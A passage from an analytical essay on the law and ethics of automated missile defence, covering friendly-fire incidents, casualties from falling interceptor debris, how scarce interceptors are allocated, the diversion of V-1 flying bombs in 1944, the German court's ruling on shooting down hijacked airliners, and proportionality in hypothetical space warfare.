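More recent Aegis crews have made the same kind of mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, after Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and missiles. The crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. One missile destroyed that jet after its two aviators had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

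The ship's identification system and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks, and that evening the link went down for about three hours. According to Air Force Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025), observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and investigators described a "false belief" that the two systems were working. A military lawyer with the carrier group was among the first to notice signs that the target was friendly. Someone then radioed "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the watch ordered a halt.

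This time the Navy faulted the captain, finding his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Software might have helped by warning the crew that the identification system was faulty, so that they did not treat a missing friendly reply as evidence of an enemy.

In the clearest friendly-fire case of the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait during an Iranian attack on the morning of 2 March, local time. All six aircrew survived. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. Ynet's *'Like getting hit by lightning twice'* cites a CBS News report that also attributes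 the shootdown to Kuwait's air force. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might suggest a ground battery. The friendly fire is well established, but nothing public shows that an automatic system caused it.

The same caution applies to an American F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December and survived. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, from CBS News, reports that CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. CENTCOM has not confirmed that a missile hit the jet, and Iran claims that the United States shot it down deliberately, according to Pavithran (2026) in *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*.

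### What comes down

Intercepting a missile can kill people even when the system identifies it correctly and hits it directly, because parts such as the missile's engine, fuel tank or warhead fall to the ground along with fragments of the interceptor. On 26 March 2026 the United Arab Emirates intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile, and wreckage landed on Sweihan Street on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. It killed two people and injured three, according to an Abu Dhabi Media Office statement quoted in Kurdistan24's *Falling Debris Kills Two in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

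By then the Emirates had intercepted hundreds of missiles and drones in about four weeks. Two deaths in one incident show that the defender sometimes has to weigh one group of civilian deaths against another, but they aren't enough to establish how many people wreckage killed across the Gulf or how many would have died without the interceptions.

In an invented example, a missile is heading for a district where it would kill 40 people on average. The defenders can try to intercept it early, over thinly populated ground, or late, over the suburbs. The early shot has a 70% chance of success, and if it succeeds, the wreckage kills 0.1 people on average. The late shot has a 90% chance of success, but if it succeeds, the wreckage kills two people on average. Failed shots cause no deaths from wreckage.

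| Plan | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No interception | 40 | 40 |
| Early shot only | (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 40) | 12.07 |
| Late shot only | (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 40) | 5.8 |
| Early shot, then late shot if needed | (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 5.8) | 1.81 |

If the defenders can fire only once, they should wait, even though the late shot's wreckage is 20 times as deadly. What matters more is the 30% chance that the early shot fails and 40 people die. If they have time and interceptors for both, they should fire early and keep the late shot in reserve, which they would need in three cases out of ten. (With four interceptors for six missiles, the defenders in the strait may not be able to afford this.)

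The last row assumes that the two shots fail independently. If the early shot missed because the missile manoeuvres well, the late shot is more likely to miss too. If its chance of hitting after an early miss is 70% instead of 90%, expected deaths rise to 0.07 + 0.3 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40) = 4.09. The sequence is still the best plan, but by a much smaller margin.

Suppose the missile is heading for a nearly empty warehouse district and would kill 1.5 people on average. The late shot would raise the expected deaths to (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 1.5) = 1.95, so the defenders would do better to let the missile land than to fire late. The early shot would reduce the expected deaths to 0.52, but if it failed, the defenders should not fire again. A system designed to destroy every incoming missile would still take the late shot, and would record a hit as a success even if it killed people.

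A program could do these calculations in well under a second. It would need an up-to-date map of where people are, a model of how wreckage falls, and realistic estimates of its chances of success. Peacetime tests over an empty range may give good estimates of those chances but provide little information for the map or the wreckage model.

The sums also leave out the chance that the object is not a missile. Suppose it might be an airliner with 290 people aboard. Firing early and then late would bring it down 97% of the time. On average, firing would kill more people than it saved if the chance of its being an airliner were above about 12%. Many people would want a far lower limit. Software can apply whatever limit the defenders choose only if it reports how likely it is that the object is not a missile. The Patriot operators' screens in 2003 just showed "missile", without that probability.

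### Is an interception an attack?

Article 49 of Protocol I counts defensive violence against the adversary as an attack, which suggests that intercepting a missile is legally an attack. If so, the rules on proportionality and precautions apply to the people under the falling wreckage. The treaty's definition of civilians does not depend on nationality, and its rules on attacks apply "in whatever territory" the attack takes place. On this reading, the defenders must count their own civilians the same way as the enemy's.

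The opposing view is that the drafters meant the proportionality rule to protect civilians other than a state's own. The law of armed conflict developed mainly to protect people from a hostile state, and leaves most of a government's dealings with its own population to domestic law and human rights law. Article 58 of Protocol I separately requires each side to do what it feasibly can to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Someone who takes this view could say that a government owes the people of Abu Dhabi shelters, warnings and careful planning, but not a proportionality assessment before each interception.

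The treaty's wording gives this second view only limited support. Article 49 mentions a state's own territory when the enemy controls it, which might imply that the rule excludes territory the state still controls. But the inference is weak, because the word "including" presents enemy-controlled territory as one example of a broader category. Nationality would also be a poor dividing line in the Emirates, where most residents are foreigners. When the authorities announced the two deaths in March, they did not yet know who the victims were.

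The first view has its own difficulty, because it is debatable whether saving civilians is a military advantage. If only the enemy's loss of one missile counts, a strict reading would weigh that loss against two deaths from wreckage and ignore the 40 people the missile would have killed. Few people would accept that result. The sensible solution is to count the lives saved, either as part of the military advantage or as a reduction in civilian harm, but Protocol I does not explicitly provide for this.

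If wreckage falls on a neutral state, the people there are not under the defenders' control, so the argument that other law governs a government's duties to its own people does not apply. One view is that they count in the proportionality assessment like any other civilians. Another leaves the damage mainly to the law of neutrality, which protects neutral territory and may entitle the state to compensation. These views can be combined, since compensating the state afterwards does not make it lawful to ignore the expected harm to its residents when deciding whether to intercept.

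A neutral state may also intercept an attack. In April 2024 Jordan shot down Iranian drones that were crossing its airspace towards Israel. Falling wreckage put Jordan's own residents at risk, while many of the people protected lived in another country. If Jordan was not a party to the conflict, Iran may not have been its "adversary" in the sense of Article 49. Human rights law would still have required Jordan to limit the danger to people on the ground.

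In most interceptions over a city, both views would permit the shot, because the missile threatens far more people than the wreckage does. But if programmers decided that the law did not require them to count the defenders' own civilians, they might leave wreckage out of the calculation. In the warehouse case, the software would then take the late shot and, on average, kill more people than the missile would have.

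## Choosing whom to save when not everyone can be saved

Even if the defenders' software counts everyone who might be under the wreckage, the defenders still have only four interceptors for six missiles. At least two missiles will almost certainly get through, and someone has to decide which places to leave unprotected.

In the same battle, the defenders could face two other decisions that are superficially similar. They might be able to jam a missile's guidance so that it falls on a thinly populated suburb instead of a crowded district. They might also discover that a ferry with 100 civilians aboard is carrying a weapon that will kill 10,000 people in the city, and have to decide whether to sink it. A program that minimised expected deaths would make all three decisions the same way, by choosing the option with the lowest expected death toll.

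Those totals leave out who creates the danger. If the defenders leave a district without an interceptor, the enemy kills the people there with a missile that was already heading for them. If they divert a missile, they endanger people it was not threatening. If they sink the ferry, they kill 100 people themselves.

### Sharing out the interceptors

Military planners call the first decision the weapon-target assignment problem. In its simplest form, each missile would kill D people if nothing stopped it, each interceptor has the same chance p of stopping its target, and the planner sends n interceptors at that missile. If interceptors succeed or fail independently, the planner wants the smallest possible total of

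D × (1 − p)ⁿ

added up over all the missiles.

In a hypothetical case, three missiles are heading for a city district, a town and a village, where they would kill 100, 40 and 10 people. The defenders have three interceptors, each of which works 80% of the time.

| Interceptors for district / town / village | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 20 + 8 + 2 | 30 |
| 2 / 1 / 0 | 4 + 8 + 10 | 22 |
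| 1 / 2 / 0 | 20 + 1.6 + 10 | 31.6 |
| 3 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 + 40 + 10 | 50.8 |

The best plan fires two interceptors at the missile heading for the district and one at the missile heading for the town, and leaves the village undefended. The district's second interceptor saves 16 people on average, compared with 8 if it defended the village. A fourth interceptor should go to the village, where it would save more people than in the town (6.4) or the district (3.2). Expected deaths would then fall to 14.

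A planner can find the best plan here by repeatedly sending the next interceptor wherever it saves the most people. This method can fail when batteries are in different places and have different chances of hitting each missile. Ten such interceptors can be assigned to ten missiles in ten billion ways, so software has an advantage over an officer with a map.

Having time to see the first results before firing again can help as much as having another interceptor. If the defenders fire one interceptor at each of the two most dangerous missiles, see what happens, and then fire the third at the most dangerous missile still flying, expected deaths fall to about 11.8, fewer than if they had fired four interceptors at once. Ninety seconds may not be enough time to do this.

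### What the planner has to decide

The program needs an estimate of the deaths each missile would cause, and a small error in that estimate can change which plan appears best. If the village figure were above 20 instead of 10, the village's first interceptor would save more people than the district's second. A few families who had fled there from the city could make that difference, but the planner might not know about them.

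Someone must also decide which harms to count, including later deaths from a power cut, and how much weight to give injuries. If a missile is heading for a barracks or for the air-defence battery that protects everyone else, they must also decide how much weight to give the soldiers there.

Fairness also matters. One interceptor for each place would give everybody the same 80% protection, but would lead to eight more expected deaths than the best plan. If the enemy repeats this attack every night, the best plan leaves the same villagers undefended every night. The planner could instead give them one of the district's interceptors in one attack out of four, chosen at random. This would raise average deaths from 22 to 24 per attack. No calculation can establish whether giving the villagers some chance of protection justifies those additional deaths.

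Last, the planner must decide how many interceptors to keep for tomorrow. If the third interceptor would save 16 people if fired tonight but probably 30 if kept for tomorrow, the planner should keep it, but that means letting people die tonight based on a forecast.

Few legal rules govern which towns to defend when not all of them can be defended. Leaving a village undefended is not an attack on it, and the duty in Article 58 to protect one's own civilians does not rank one town above another. Human rights law would rule out some criteria, such as religion or ethnicity.

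### Ukraine's shortage in 2026

Ukraine has had to make these choices all year. The American Patriot is its only system that reliably stops Russian ballistic missiles, and interceptors for it are scarce. The Kyiv Independent's *Allies pledge 35 Patriot missiles for Ukraine* reports that Ukraine used 24 interceptors on one night in February, when allies were promising it 35 more. Ukraine needs an estimated 2,000 a year to protect its key civilian, energy and military sites, but the manufacturer produced 620 last year for all its customers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Putin escalates ballistic missile attacks as Patriot shortages leave Ukraine defenseless*. The war with Iran then used up much of the American stock.

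Ukraine stopped none of the 23 ballistic missiles in a Russian attack on 6 July that killed at least 20 people (Ogirenko and Smilianets, 2026, *Russian strikes kill 20, exposing Ukraine's air-defense shortage*). In October it stopped 7% of ballistic missiles (Axe, 2026, *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*). On 2 December, after strikes that killed at least 17 people, the Pentagon had still not approved another 60 interceptors (The Straits Times, *Ukraine appeals for more air defences*).

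Ukraine has too few batteries to shield every city, and Russia mixes ballistic missiles with cruise missiles, drones and decoys, according to the Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). In UNIAN's *РФ може запускати по Україні до 300 балістичних ракет щомісяця*, Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat described asking allies for a few missiles at a time to cover one site or another.

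Crews have also started firing fewer interceptors at each missile. A Patriot system typically uses up to three against one ballistic missile, but Ukraine has been using one, a former air-defence officer says in Hindustan Times' *Ukraine’s Six-Part Strategy to Survive the Global Run on Patriot Missiles*. Ihnat adds that human operators are often necessary because automated systems can fire many more.

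With the invented 80% success rate, three interceptors fired at one missile have a 99.2% chance of stopping it, while three fired at different missiles stop 2.4 of them on average. Firing a second interceptor at a missile makes sense only if that missile threatens more than five times as many people as one that nobody is shooting at. So the Ukrainian crews are probably right to fire one interceptor at each missile when the missiles are heading for similar targets. Programmers could write the same rule into software, so Ihnat's remark doesn't show that machines cannot ration. But it does suggest that a firing rule suited to plentiful ammunition becomes harmful in a shortage, and that someone has to notice when this happens and change the rule.

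An enemy can also learn how the defenders share out their interceptors. Russia often aims strikes of fewer than ten ballistic missiles at areas without advanced air defences, according to Hindustan Times' *Ukraine's air shield depletes without US interceptors as Russia escalates attack*. It has also switched to jet-powered drones that are too fast for most of Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones, so Ukraine must use expensive missiles against them, according to Defense News' *Ukraine is building a patchwork antiballistic defense, one stopgap at a time* (2026). A program that treats the next attack as fixed will not account for how the enemy responds to its choices. If it always abandons villages, the enemy may start attacking them, so choosing randomly between places has a military use as well as a moral one.

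Interceptors stop so few missiles that people also need other protection. "The best protection against ballistic missiles is concrete," Ihnat said. If shelters halved the deaths in the invented village, they would save five people without using an interceptor. The places a planner expects to leave undefended have the strongest claim to shelters and early warnings.

### Moving the danger: London in 1944

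In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1s, pilotless flying bombs, at London. The bombs' guidance was inaccurate, so German engineers needed to know where they were landing. Britain censored its newspapers, and German aircraft could not safely photograph the city. The Germans therefore asked their spies in London to report the time and place of each impact, as Burri (2016) explains in *London under attack*. Many of those spies were British double agents.

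Many bombs were falling short of the centre, to the south-east, and the British saw a way to make later ones land even further from it. An agent could report where a bomb that flew further had landed, but give the time at which another had fallen short. The Germans knew when they had launched each bomb, so they would match the report to the wrong one, conclude that they were overshooting and reduce the range.

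Using double agents' false reports to shift German flying bombs away from central London would probably have greatly reduced deaths there and caused a smaller increase in parts of South London, according to *Why moral theorizing needs real cases* (Burri, 2020). The officials in charge of deception favoured the plan, but ministers in the War Cabinet opposed it. Double agents did send such reports in the summer of 1944, though it is uncertain how far they shifted the bombs.

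Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bombs would have killed 3,000 people in central London and 1,000 in South London, and that the deception changed this to 1,500 and 1,600. The deception would have saved 900 lives overall, but 600 more people would have died in South London. They would have a complaint that the undefended villagers do not, because their own government would have steered the bombs towards them. The government could not have warned them either, since a warning might have exposed the agents.

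The deception's defenders can reasonably reply that everyone in London was already in danger, that the Germans were still doing the killing, and that nobody could know which South Londoners would die. The case resembles the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think diverting it is permissible. Burri nevertheless concludes that the ministers had moral reason for their qualms. Even someone who would approve the deception can accept that, because a plan can be justified overall and still wrong the people it puts in danger.

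### The law on redirecting a missile

Defenders today might redirect a missile by jamming it or hacking its controls. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, examines several hypothetical cases.

In one case, a state takes control of an incoming missile and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood of the country that launched it. This is a new attack directed at civilians, so it is unlawful even if the missile would have killed people in the defending state. The duty to protect one's own civilians does not excuse it, because that duty requires only feasible measures, and the analysis does not count an unlawful measure as feasible. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (van Benthem, 2021) also treats sending a missile back as an attack, and it uses the word "feasible" to resolve the conflict between the duty to protect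 one's own civilians and the duty not to attack civilians.

If the defenders steer the missile onto their own territory, they are not attacking "the adversary", so CCDCOE does not classify the act as an attack, and the rule on proportionality does not apply. People there still have a right to life under human rights law. The state may violate that right if it deliberately redirects the missile at them, or starts a struggle for control of it that it could easily lose.

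The law's requirements are less clear when a state diverts a missile from 100 of its own people towards 10 others. *Finogenov v. Russia*, one of the human rights cases that van Benthem cites, offers some guidance. In 2002 gunmen held more than 900 hostages in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a narcotic gas before storming the building, and about 125 hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas, partly because it left the hostages a high chance of survival, but found that Russia had violated their right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly. A state may therefore sometimes endanger people to save a larger number. The ruling gives less support to a diversion that is almost certain to kill the 10.

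The rules can also give a strange answer when diverting a missile would endanger nobody. In another of CCDCOE's cases, an attacker learns that its missile is about to hit a house full of civilians and steers it into an empty car park. CCDCOE concludes that this appears to break the ban on attacking civilian objects, because preventing civilian casualties is not in itself a military objective, though it acknowledges that the attacker also has a duty to cancel the original strike. Adil Haque would treat the diversion as a cancellation, which is surely the better result. Software that applied the ban literally could let the missile hit the house.

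### Whether the lives saved count

The ferry differs from all of these because the defenders would be using their own weapon. Suppose first that the defenders are certain what it is carrying. The enemy is then using the ferry for military action, which makes it a military objective, and the defenders may attack it if the harm to the 100 passengers is not excessive.

Legal scholars disagree about whether those deaths would be "incidental". Luigi Daniele argues that civilian harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. If there were one weapon and 100 passengers, his test would make the attack indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, whatever it achieved. Sari replies in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that harm is incidental if it is an undesired consequence of attacking a military objective, even if civilians far outnumber the targets. In the Lieber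 Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* (2025), he points out that Daniele's test would forbid firing a rocket at an armoured vehicle if the explosion would break some windows. Sari's reading is closer to what armed forces do, including in their collateral damage estimates.

Both would forbid a different plan with the same numbers. Suppose the passengers are the families of enemy officers, and the plan is to kill them to frighten the officers out of launching the weapon from somewhere else. The rule of distinction prohibits this attack on civilians, even if 100 deaths would prevent 10,000.

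If the passengers' deaths are incidental, the defenders must weigh them against the military advantage. As with interceptions, it is unsettled whether saving civilians counts as part of that advantage. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I takes the narrow view that only captured ground and losses to the enemy's forces count. On that view, destroying a weapon that is useful only for terrorising civilians would bring little military advantage, because its loss would barely weaken the enemy's army.

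Haque and Winter disagree. Haque has argued that an attack can justify civilian deaths only by preventing the enemy from inflicting substantially greater harm on the attacker's forces or on civilians. On this view, as in Winter's calculation, the 10,000 lives are the main reason for sinking the ferry.

The narrow reading helps stop governments from excusing enormous civilian harm. Almost any bombing campaign might save lives by shortening the war, and a government could count every such life in its favour. In a 2024 report that Sari quotes, the ICRC warned that some recent interpretations define military advantage increasingly broadly while leaving out long-term harm to civilians. But the treaty already limits the advantage to what is "concrete and direct", so the defenders could count the people a loaded weapon is about to kill without counting those an earlier peace might save. That seems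 the most sensible reading, though a programmer could not treat it as settled law.

Whichever reading the defenders adopt, they may not discount the passengers for being enemy nationals, as Sari notes.

### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar choice in peacetime. A law that took effect in 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. The court struck the law down on 15 February 2006.

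The judges held that shooting down the aircraft would treat the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others. This would violate their right to life and their human dignity, which the German constitution protects absolutely. The government's supporters argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. It also rejected the idea that people who board a plane accept the risk of being shot down.

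Part of the reasoning was that the authorities would have only minutes to find out what was happening on board, and might shoot down an aircraft whose passengers were about to overpower the hijackers. But the objection based on dignity would have remained even if the authorities had known everything. It did not apply to a plane with only hijackers aboard, because they would be responsible for their own situation.

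The ruling is stricter than the law of armed conflict, which accepts that a lawful attack may kill civilians. The judges were not ruling on war, so they did not settle what German forces could do about an enemy weapon on a ferry. The comparison is still uncomfortable because war may give the defenders a legal right to kill the ferry passengers, who are no more to blame than those on the airliner. The ferry passengers might have lived for decades, while the airliner's passengers were probably about to die whatever the air force did.

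### Three moral answers

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. They would sink the ferry if doing so killed 100 people and saved 10,000, or even if it saved only 101. The best objection is that the same calculation would permit killing the officers' families. The objection also applies to real wars. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, asks whether deliberately targeting non-combatants can ever be justified, and lists the fire-bombing of German cities and the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki among the historical cases.

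A careful consequentialist can answer that a firm ban on targeting civilians saves more lives in the long run, because wartime leaders exaggerate what killing civilians will achieve. This argument is persuasive, and it is also a reason not to let a machine recalculate in every battle whether targeting civilians would save more lives.

On a rights-based view, each passenger has a right not to be killed for other people's benefit, however many would benefit. The German court reasoned this way. Critics reply that the people in the city have rights too, and that refusing to act becomes harder to defend as their number rises from 10,000 to a million. Many who believe in such rights therefore allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that Britain could justify bombing German cities while it faced imminent defeat by the Nazis, but not later in the war. Such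 exceptions make the view more plausible, but a programmer must then decide what counts as a catastrophe, which is no easier than deciding what counts as excessive.

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. It permits an otherwise acceptable act that causes harm if the harm is neither the goal nor the means of achieving it, and if the good is important enough to justify the harm. The doctrine can permit sinking the ferry, because the defenders want to destroy the weapon and would be glad if every passenger survived, but it forbids killing the families, because that plan works only if they die.

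The usual objection is that the passengers die whether or not the attacker intended it, and that an attacker can call almost any death unintended. Software adds a difficulty because it has no intentions to examine. But a reviewer can examine the plan instead, by imagining it without the civilians and asking whether the attack would still achieve its aim. If it would not, the civilians' deaths are part of the method. A program might even run this test on its own simulations.

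Of the three answers, double effect is closest to existing law and easiest to turn into a check on a machine, but it doesn't establish how many deaths a given benefit justifies. Following the law also doesn't guarantee a morally acceptable result. According to Sari, the legal scholar Charles Trumbull defends the proportionality rule as a compromise that limits the harm of war in general, but accepts that it may permit wrongful attacks in particular cases.

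### A two per cent chance

Now suppose the defenders are no longer certain that the weapon is aboard the ferry, and think there is only a 2% chance that it is. The expected number of deaths if they leave the ferry alone is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, while sinking it kills 100 people. A program that minimised expected deaths would sink the ferry at any probability above 1%.

Schmitt and Schauss's formula gives the same answer if the defenders measure both values in lives. The value of stopping the weapon is then 200, and the harm to innocent passengers is 0.98 × 100 = 98.

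If the defenders followed this policy with 50 such ferries, they would on average save more people than they killed. They would save 10,000 by sinking the one armed ferry, with 100 people aboard, but they would also sink 49 innocent ferries and kill 4,900 people who had nothing to do with any weapon.

The law rules out the attack before the defenders get to this calculation. In doubt, they must presume that the ferry is civilian, and a 2% suspicion falls far short of even the loosest standard that states have adopted. It also falls short of the minimum level of evidence that Haque would require. The size of the possible catastrophe is irrelevant at 2%, because the defenders have no lawful target whose destruction could bring a military advantage.

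There are good reasons for the law to be this strict. Nobody has records of enough armed ferries to distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance, but at 0.5% the expected deaths from leaving the ferry alone fall to 50, and the calculation no longer favours sinking it. The larger the imagined disaster, the less evidence is needed to justify an attack. If the weapon could kill a million people, a chance of just over one in 10,000 would be enough. An enemy who knew this could start a rumour that led the defenders to massacre the people on the ferry.

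Expected values are much safer for allocating interceptors than for deciding whether to attack the ferry. A wrong estimate in allocation sends an interceptor to the wrong town and fewer people are saved, whereas a wrong estimate about the ferry means the defenders kill 100 people who were in no danger. A system could therefore be allowed to minimise expected deaths when it chooses which missiles to stop, but be barred from considering an attack on the ferry until the evidence passes a separate test.

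A 2% chance of 10,000 deaths is still too serious to ignore. The defenders could order the ferry to stop and send a boarding party. Suppose that, if the weapon is there, the enemy has a 10% chance of firing it before the party finds it. Otherwise the defenders find it and, at worst, have to sink the ferry with everyone aboard. The expected number of deaths, leaving out the risk to the boarding party, is

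0.02 × (0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100) = 21.8

Boarding the ferry is far better than sinking it or leaving it alone, but a program with only those two options could not choose to board. Boarding remains better than sinking unless the enemy has about an even chance of firing first.

The defenders could not board the ferry in the ninety seconds after the destroyer launches its missiles. If they had no other way to stop the ferry or learn more about it, the presumption would still protect the passengers, and the defenders would have to accept a 2% chance of losing 10,000 people.

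## Freighters and habitats in space

The city, freighter and destroyer in the strait could have counterparts in space: a habitat where thousands of people live, a crewed cargo ship that supplies it, and an enemy craft that fires on it. Nobody has built any of these, but real law and physics would govern a battle between them and change some of the answers that worked at sea.

### What exists and what is hypothetical

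The International Space Station and China's Tiangong usually house about ten people between them. The cargo craft that supply them carry no crew. Almost everything else in orbit is a satellite or debris. *Humanity on the final frontier* (Kuplic and Sawmiller, 2024) puts the number of satellites in April 2023 at about 10,290. Many serve both civilians and armed forces. Starlink, for example, sells internet access to households and also carries the signals Ukraine uses to steer drones.

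In 1974 the Soviet Union launched a military station into orbit with a 23 mm cannon, and its test firing was apparently the only time anyone has fired a gun in space. The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that the US Air Force secretary said on 14 September 2026 that the United States has weapons in orbit. Armies have jammed satellite signals, but Kuplic and Sawmiller wrote in 2024 that no war had yet included attacks in space.

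Large habitats, crewed freighters and space fleets are hypothetical, and all the numbers given for them below are invented.

### Which law applies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. It also bans military bases on the Moon. States must act with "due regard" for one another's interests. Article III requires them to follow international law, which the ICRC takes to include the law of armed conflict.

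Protocol I gives less help because, as in war at sea, it mainly protects people on land. Under the interpretation in *Applying Core Principles of International Humanitarian Law to Military Operations in Space*, it could cover patients whose ambulances navigate by satellite, but people on a habitat would depend on customary law. Stephens and Steer (2016) argue in *Conflicts in Space* that customary law applies in space, partly because the International Court of Justice has held that the law of armed conflict applies to all forms of warfare and to future weapons.

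The *Woomera Manual*, a restatement of the law on military activities in space, takes the same position. Like the San Remo Manual, it does not bind states, though 24 of them commented on a draft. Its rule on proportionality repeats the wording of Protocol I and applies it to attacks "involving a military space operation". In *Outer Space as a Military Operational Domain and ‘The Law’*, the space lawyer von der Dunk (2024) writes that proportionality is much harder to calculate in space because of debris and satellites with several uses.

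The Woomera Manual's editors concluded that jamming a satellite is unlikely to count as an attack. *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2024) reports that no state has called the jamming of its satellites a use of force in more than 60 years, although states treat early-warning satellites as an exception. The ICRC would apply the rules on attacks to operations that disable a space object without damaging it. For a television satellite, this disagreement is mostly about inconvenience. But if an enemy jams the signals guiding a freighter as it docks, the freighter may crash into the habitat and kill people. The manual counts a cyber operation as an attack if it causes death or damage, and the same reasoning should cover jamming that foreseeably kills. A program that classed all jamming as harmless would skip the proportionality check even in such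 cases.

The naval rules on merchant ships do not transfer easily either. Sloan and Pennington (2026), in *Targets, Treaties, and Trade Secrets*, warn against borrowing maritime law for space, where almost no state practice supports it. A spacecraft's flag is also a poor guide to whose property it is. A Russian state company owns the satellite Express AM7, the European company Airbus built it, and a German company sells its capacity to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. A United Nations register lists the general function of most space objects, but a state can describe a weapon as a repair craft, and the same spacecraft may even serve as both. In 2022 a Chinese satellite captured a dead navigation satellite and towed it to another orbit, and it could presumably do the same to a working one.

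Even the legal status of crews is uncertain. Space law calls astronauts "envoys" of humankind and promises them help, while the law of armed conflict would treat military astronauts as combatants. Stephens and Steer suggest protecting those who take no part in hostile acts. They compare these astronauts to the British and French explorers Flinders and Baudin, who met off Australia in 1802 while their countries were at war and exchanged information instead of fighting. A system that recognised only the uniform or the spacecraft could not tell which astronauts were taking part in hostile acts.

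### One hull for everyone

A missile that hits a city usually leaves most of it standing. People in a habitat share one supply of air, power and cooling, so a single hit can endanger them all, and the object that hits them can be tiny. An aluminium ball one centimetre across weighs about 1.4 grams. At 10 kilometres per second its energy is

½ × 0.0014 × 10,000² = 70,000 joules

or about 40 times that of a rifle bullet.

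How long people then have depends on the size of the hole and of the habitat. If nobody patches the hole or adds air, the pressure halves in roughly

0.69 × V ÷ (200 × A) seconds

where V is the volume of air in cubic metres and A is the area of the hole in square metres. A station of 1,000 cubic metres, about the size of the International Space Station, would lose half its pressure through a hole 10 centimetres wide in about seven minutes. A habitat with a thousand times the volume would take five days. Large habitats might therefore survive small holes better than today's stations do, unless the hull tears or the hit destroys the only cooling plant. To estimate the harm, software would need to know about airtight doors, spare equipment and lifeboats, and the enemy would probably keep those plans secret.

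An average can also make a small chance of mass death look the same as a near-certain but much smaller loss. Suppose a strike on a warship near a habitat of 5,000 people has a 2% chance of breaking the hull and killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 100, the same as for a strike on a town that is almost certain to kill about 100 people. A casualty threshold would treat the two strikes alike. The law does not settle whether a commander should, but a commander has a practical reason to be more cautious near the habitat. If the real chance is 4%, the expected number of deaths doubles, and there are no records of past hits on habitats to check the 2% estimate against. The system should at least report the worst case alongside the average.

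An enemy could also bolt a military radar to the habitat's hull. Kuplic and Sawmiller discuss a similar real case, civilian satellites that carry military equipment. Some lawyers might treat only the equipment as a military objective and count damage to the rest of the satellite as incidental harm. Others would treat the whole satellite as the objective, and many states would then leave its civilian parts out of the proportionality assessment. Under the second view, damage to the habitat's hull would not count, but harm to the 5,000 civilians who need it to breathe still would. A program that stopped counting harm once it labelled the structure a military objective would wrongly leave them out.

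### Debris and the years after an attack

Fragments from a strike in orbit keep circling, often for decades if they are high enough. On Earth they soon hit the ground, so planners who bomb a barracks can be essentially certain of sparing a hospital three kilometres away. In 2007 China destroyed a 960 kg weather satellite at an altitude of 845 kilometres, and within three months the debris had spread across altitudes from 200 to more than 4,000 kilometres. Kuplic and Sawmiller report that over 2,800 trackable pieces remain, along with hundreds of thousands of smaller ones. In 2021 Russia destroyed a dead satellite at about 480 kilometres, and the debris endangered the International Space Station. The seven people aboard, two of them Russian, took shelter in their docked capsules.

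With a habitat in the path of such debris, the expected harm depends on when analysts stop counting. Suppose the debris from one attack adds a 0.1% chance each year that a fragment destroys a habitat of 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 5 in the first year, but over 30 years it is

5,000 × (1 − 0.999³⁰) ≈ 148

If a second habitat of the same size opens after ten years and faces the same risk, the total rises to about 247, including people who were not yet born when the commander decided to fire.

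Lawyers have not agreed how remote a harm from debris can be and still count, just as they have not for deaths from a power cut. The Pentagon's manual includes "immediate or direct harms" that an attack foreseeably causes and excludes remote ones. A collision 20 years later is hardly immediate, but anyone who fills a busy orbit with fragments can foresee that they may hit something. Kuplic and Sawmiller treat long-lived debris as a serious proportionality concern. They apply the usual standard of what a commander could reasonably know, ideally including forecasts of how the debris will spread and who plans to use the orbit. That standard does not specify how many years of future harm a programmer should make the AI consider.

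A chain reaction would make the total even less certain. Fragments may hit other satellites and produce more fragments, until whole regions of orbit become unusable. This is called the Kessler syndrome, after the NASA researcher who proposed it in 1978.

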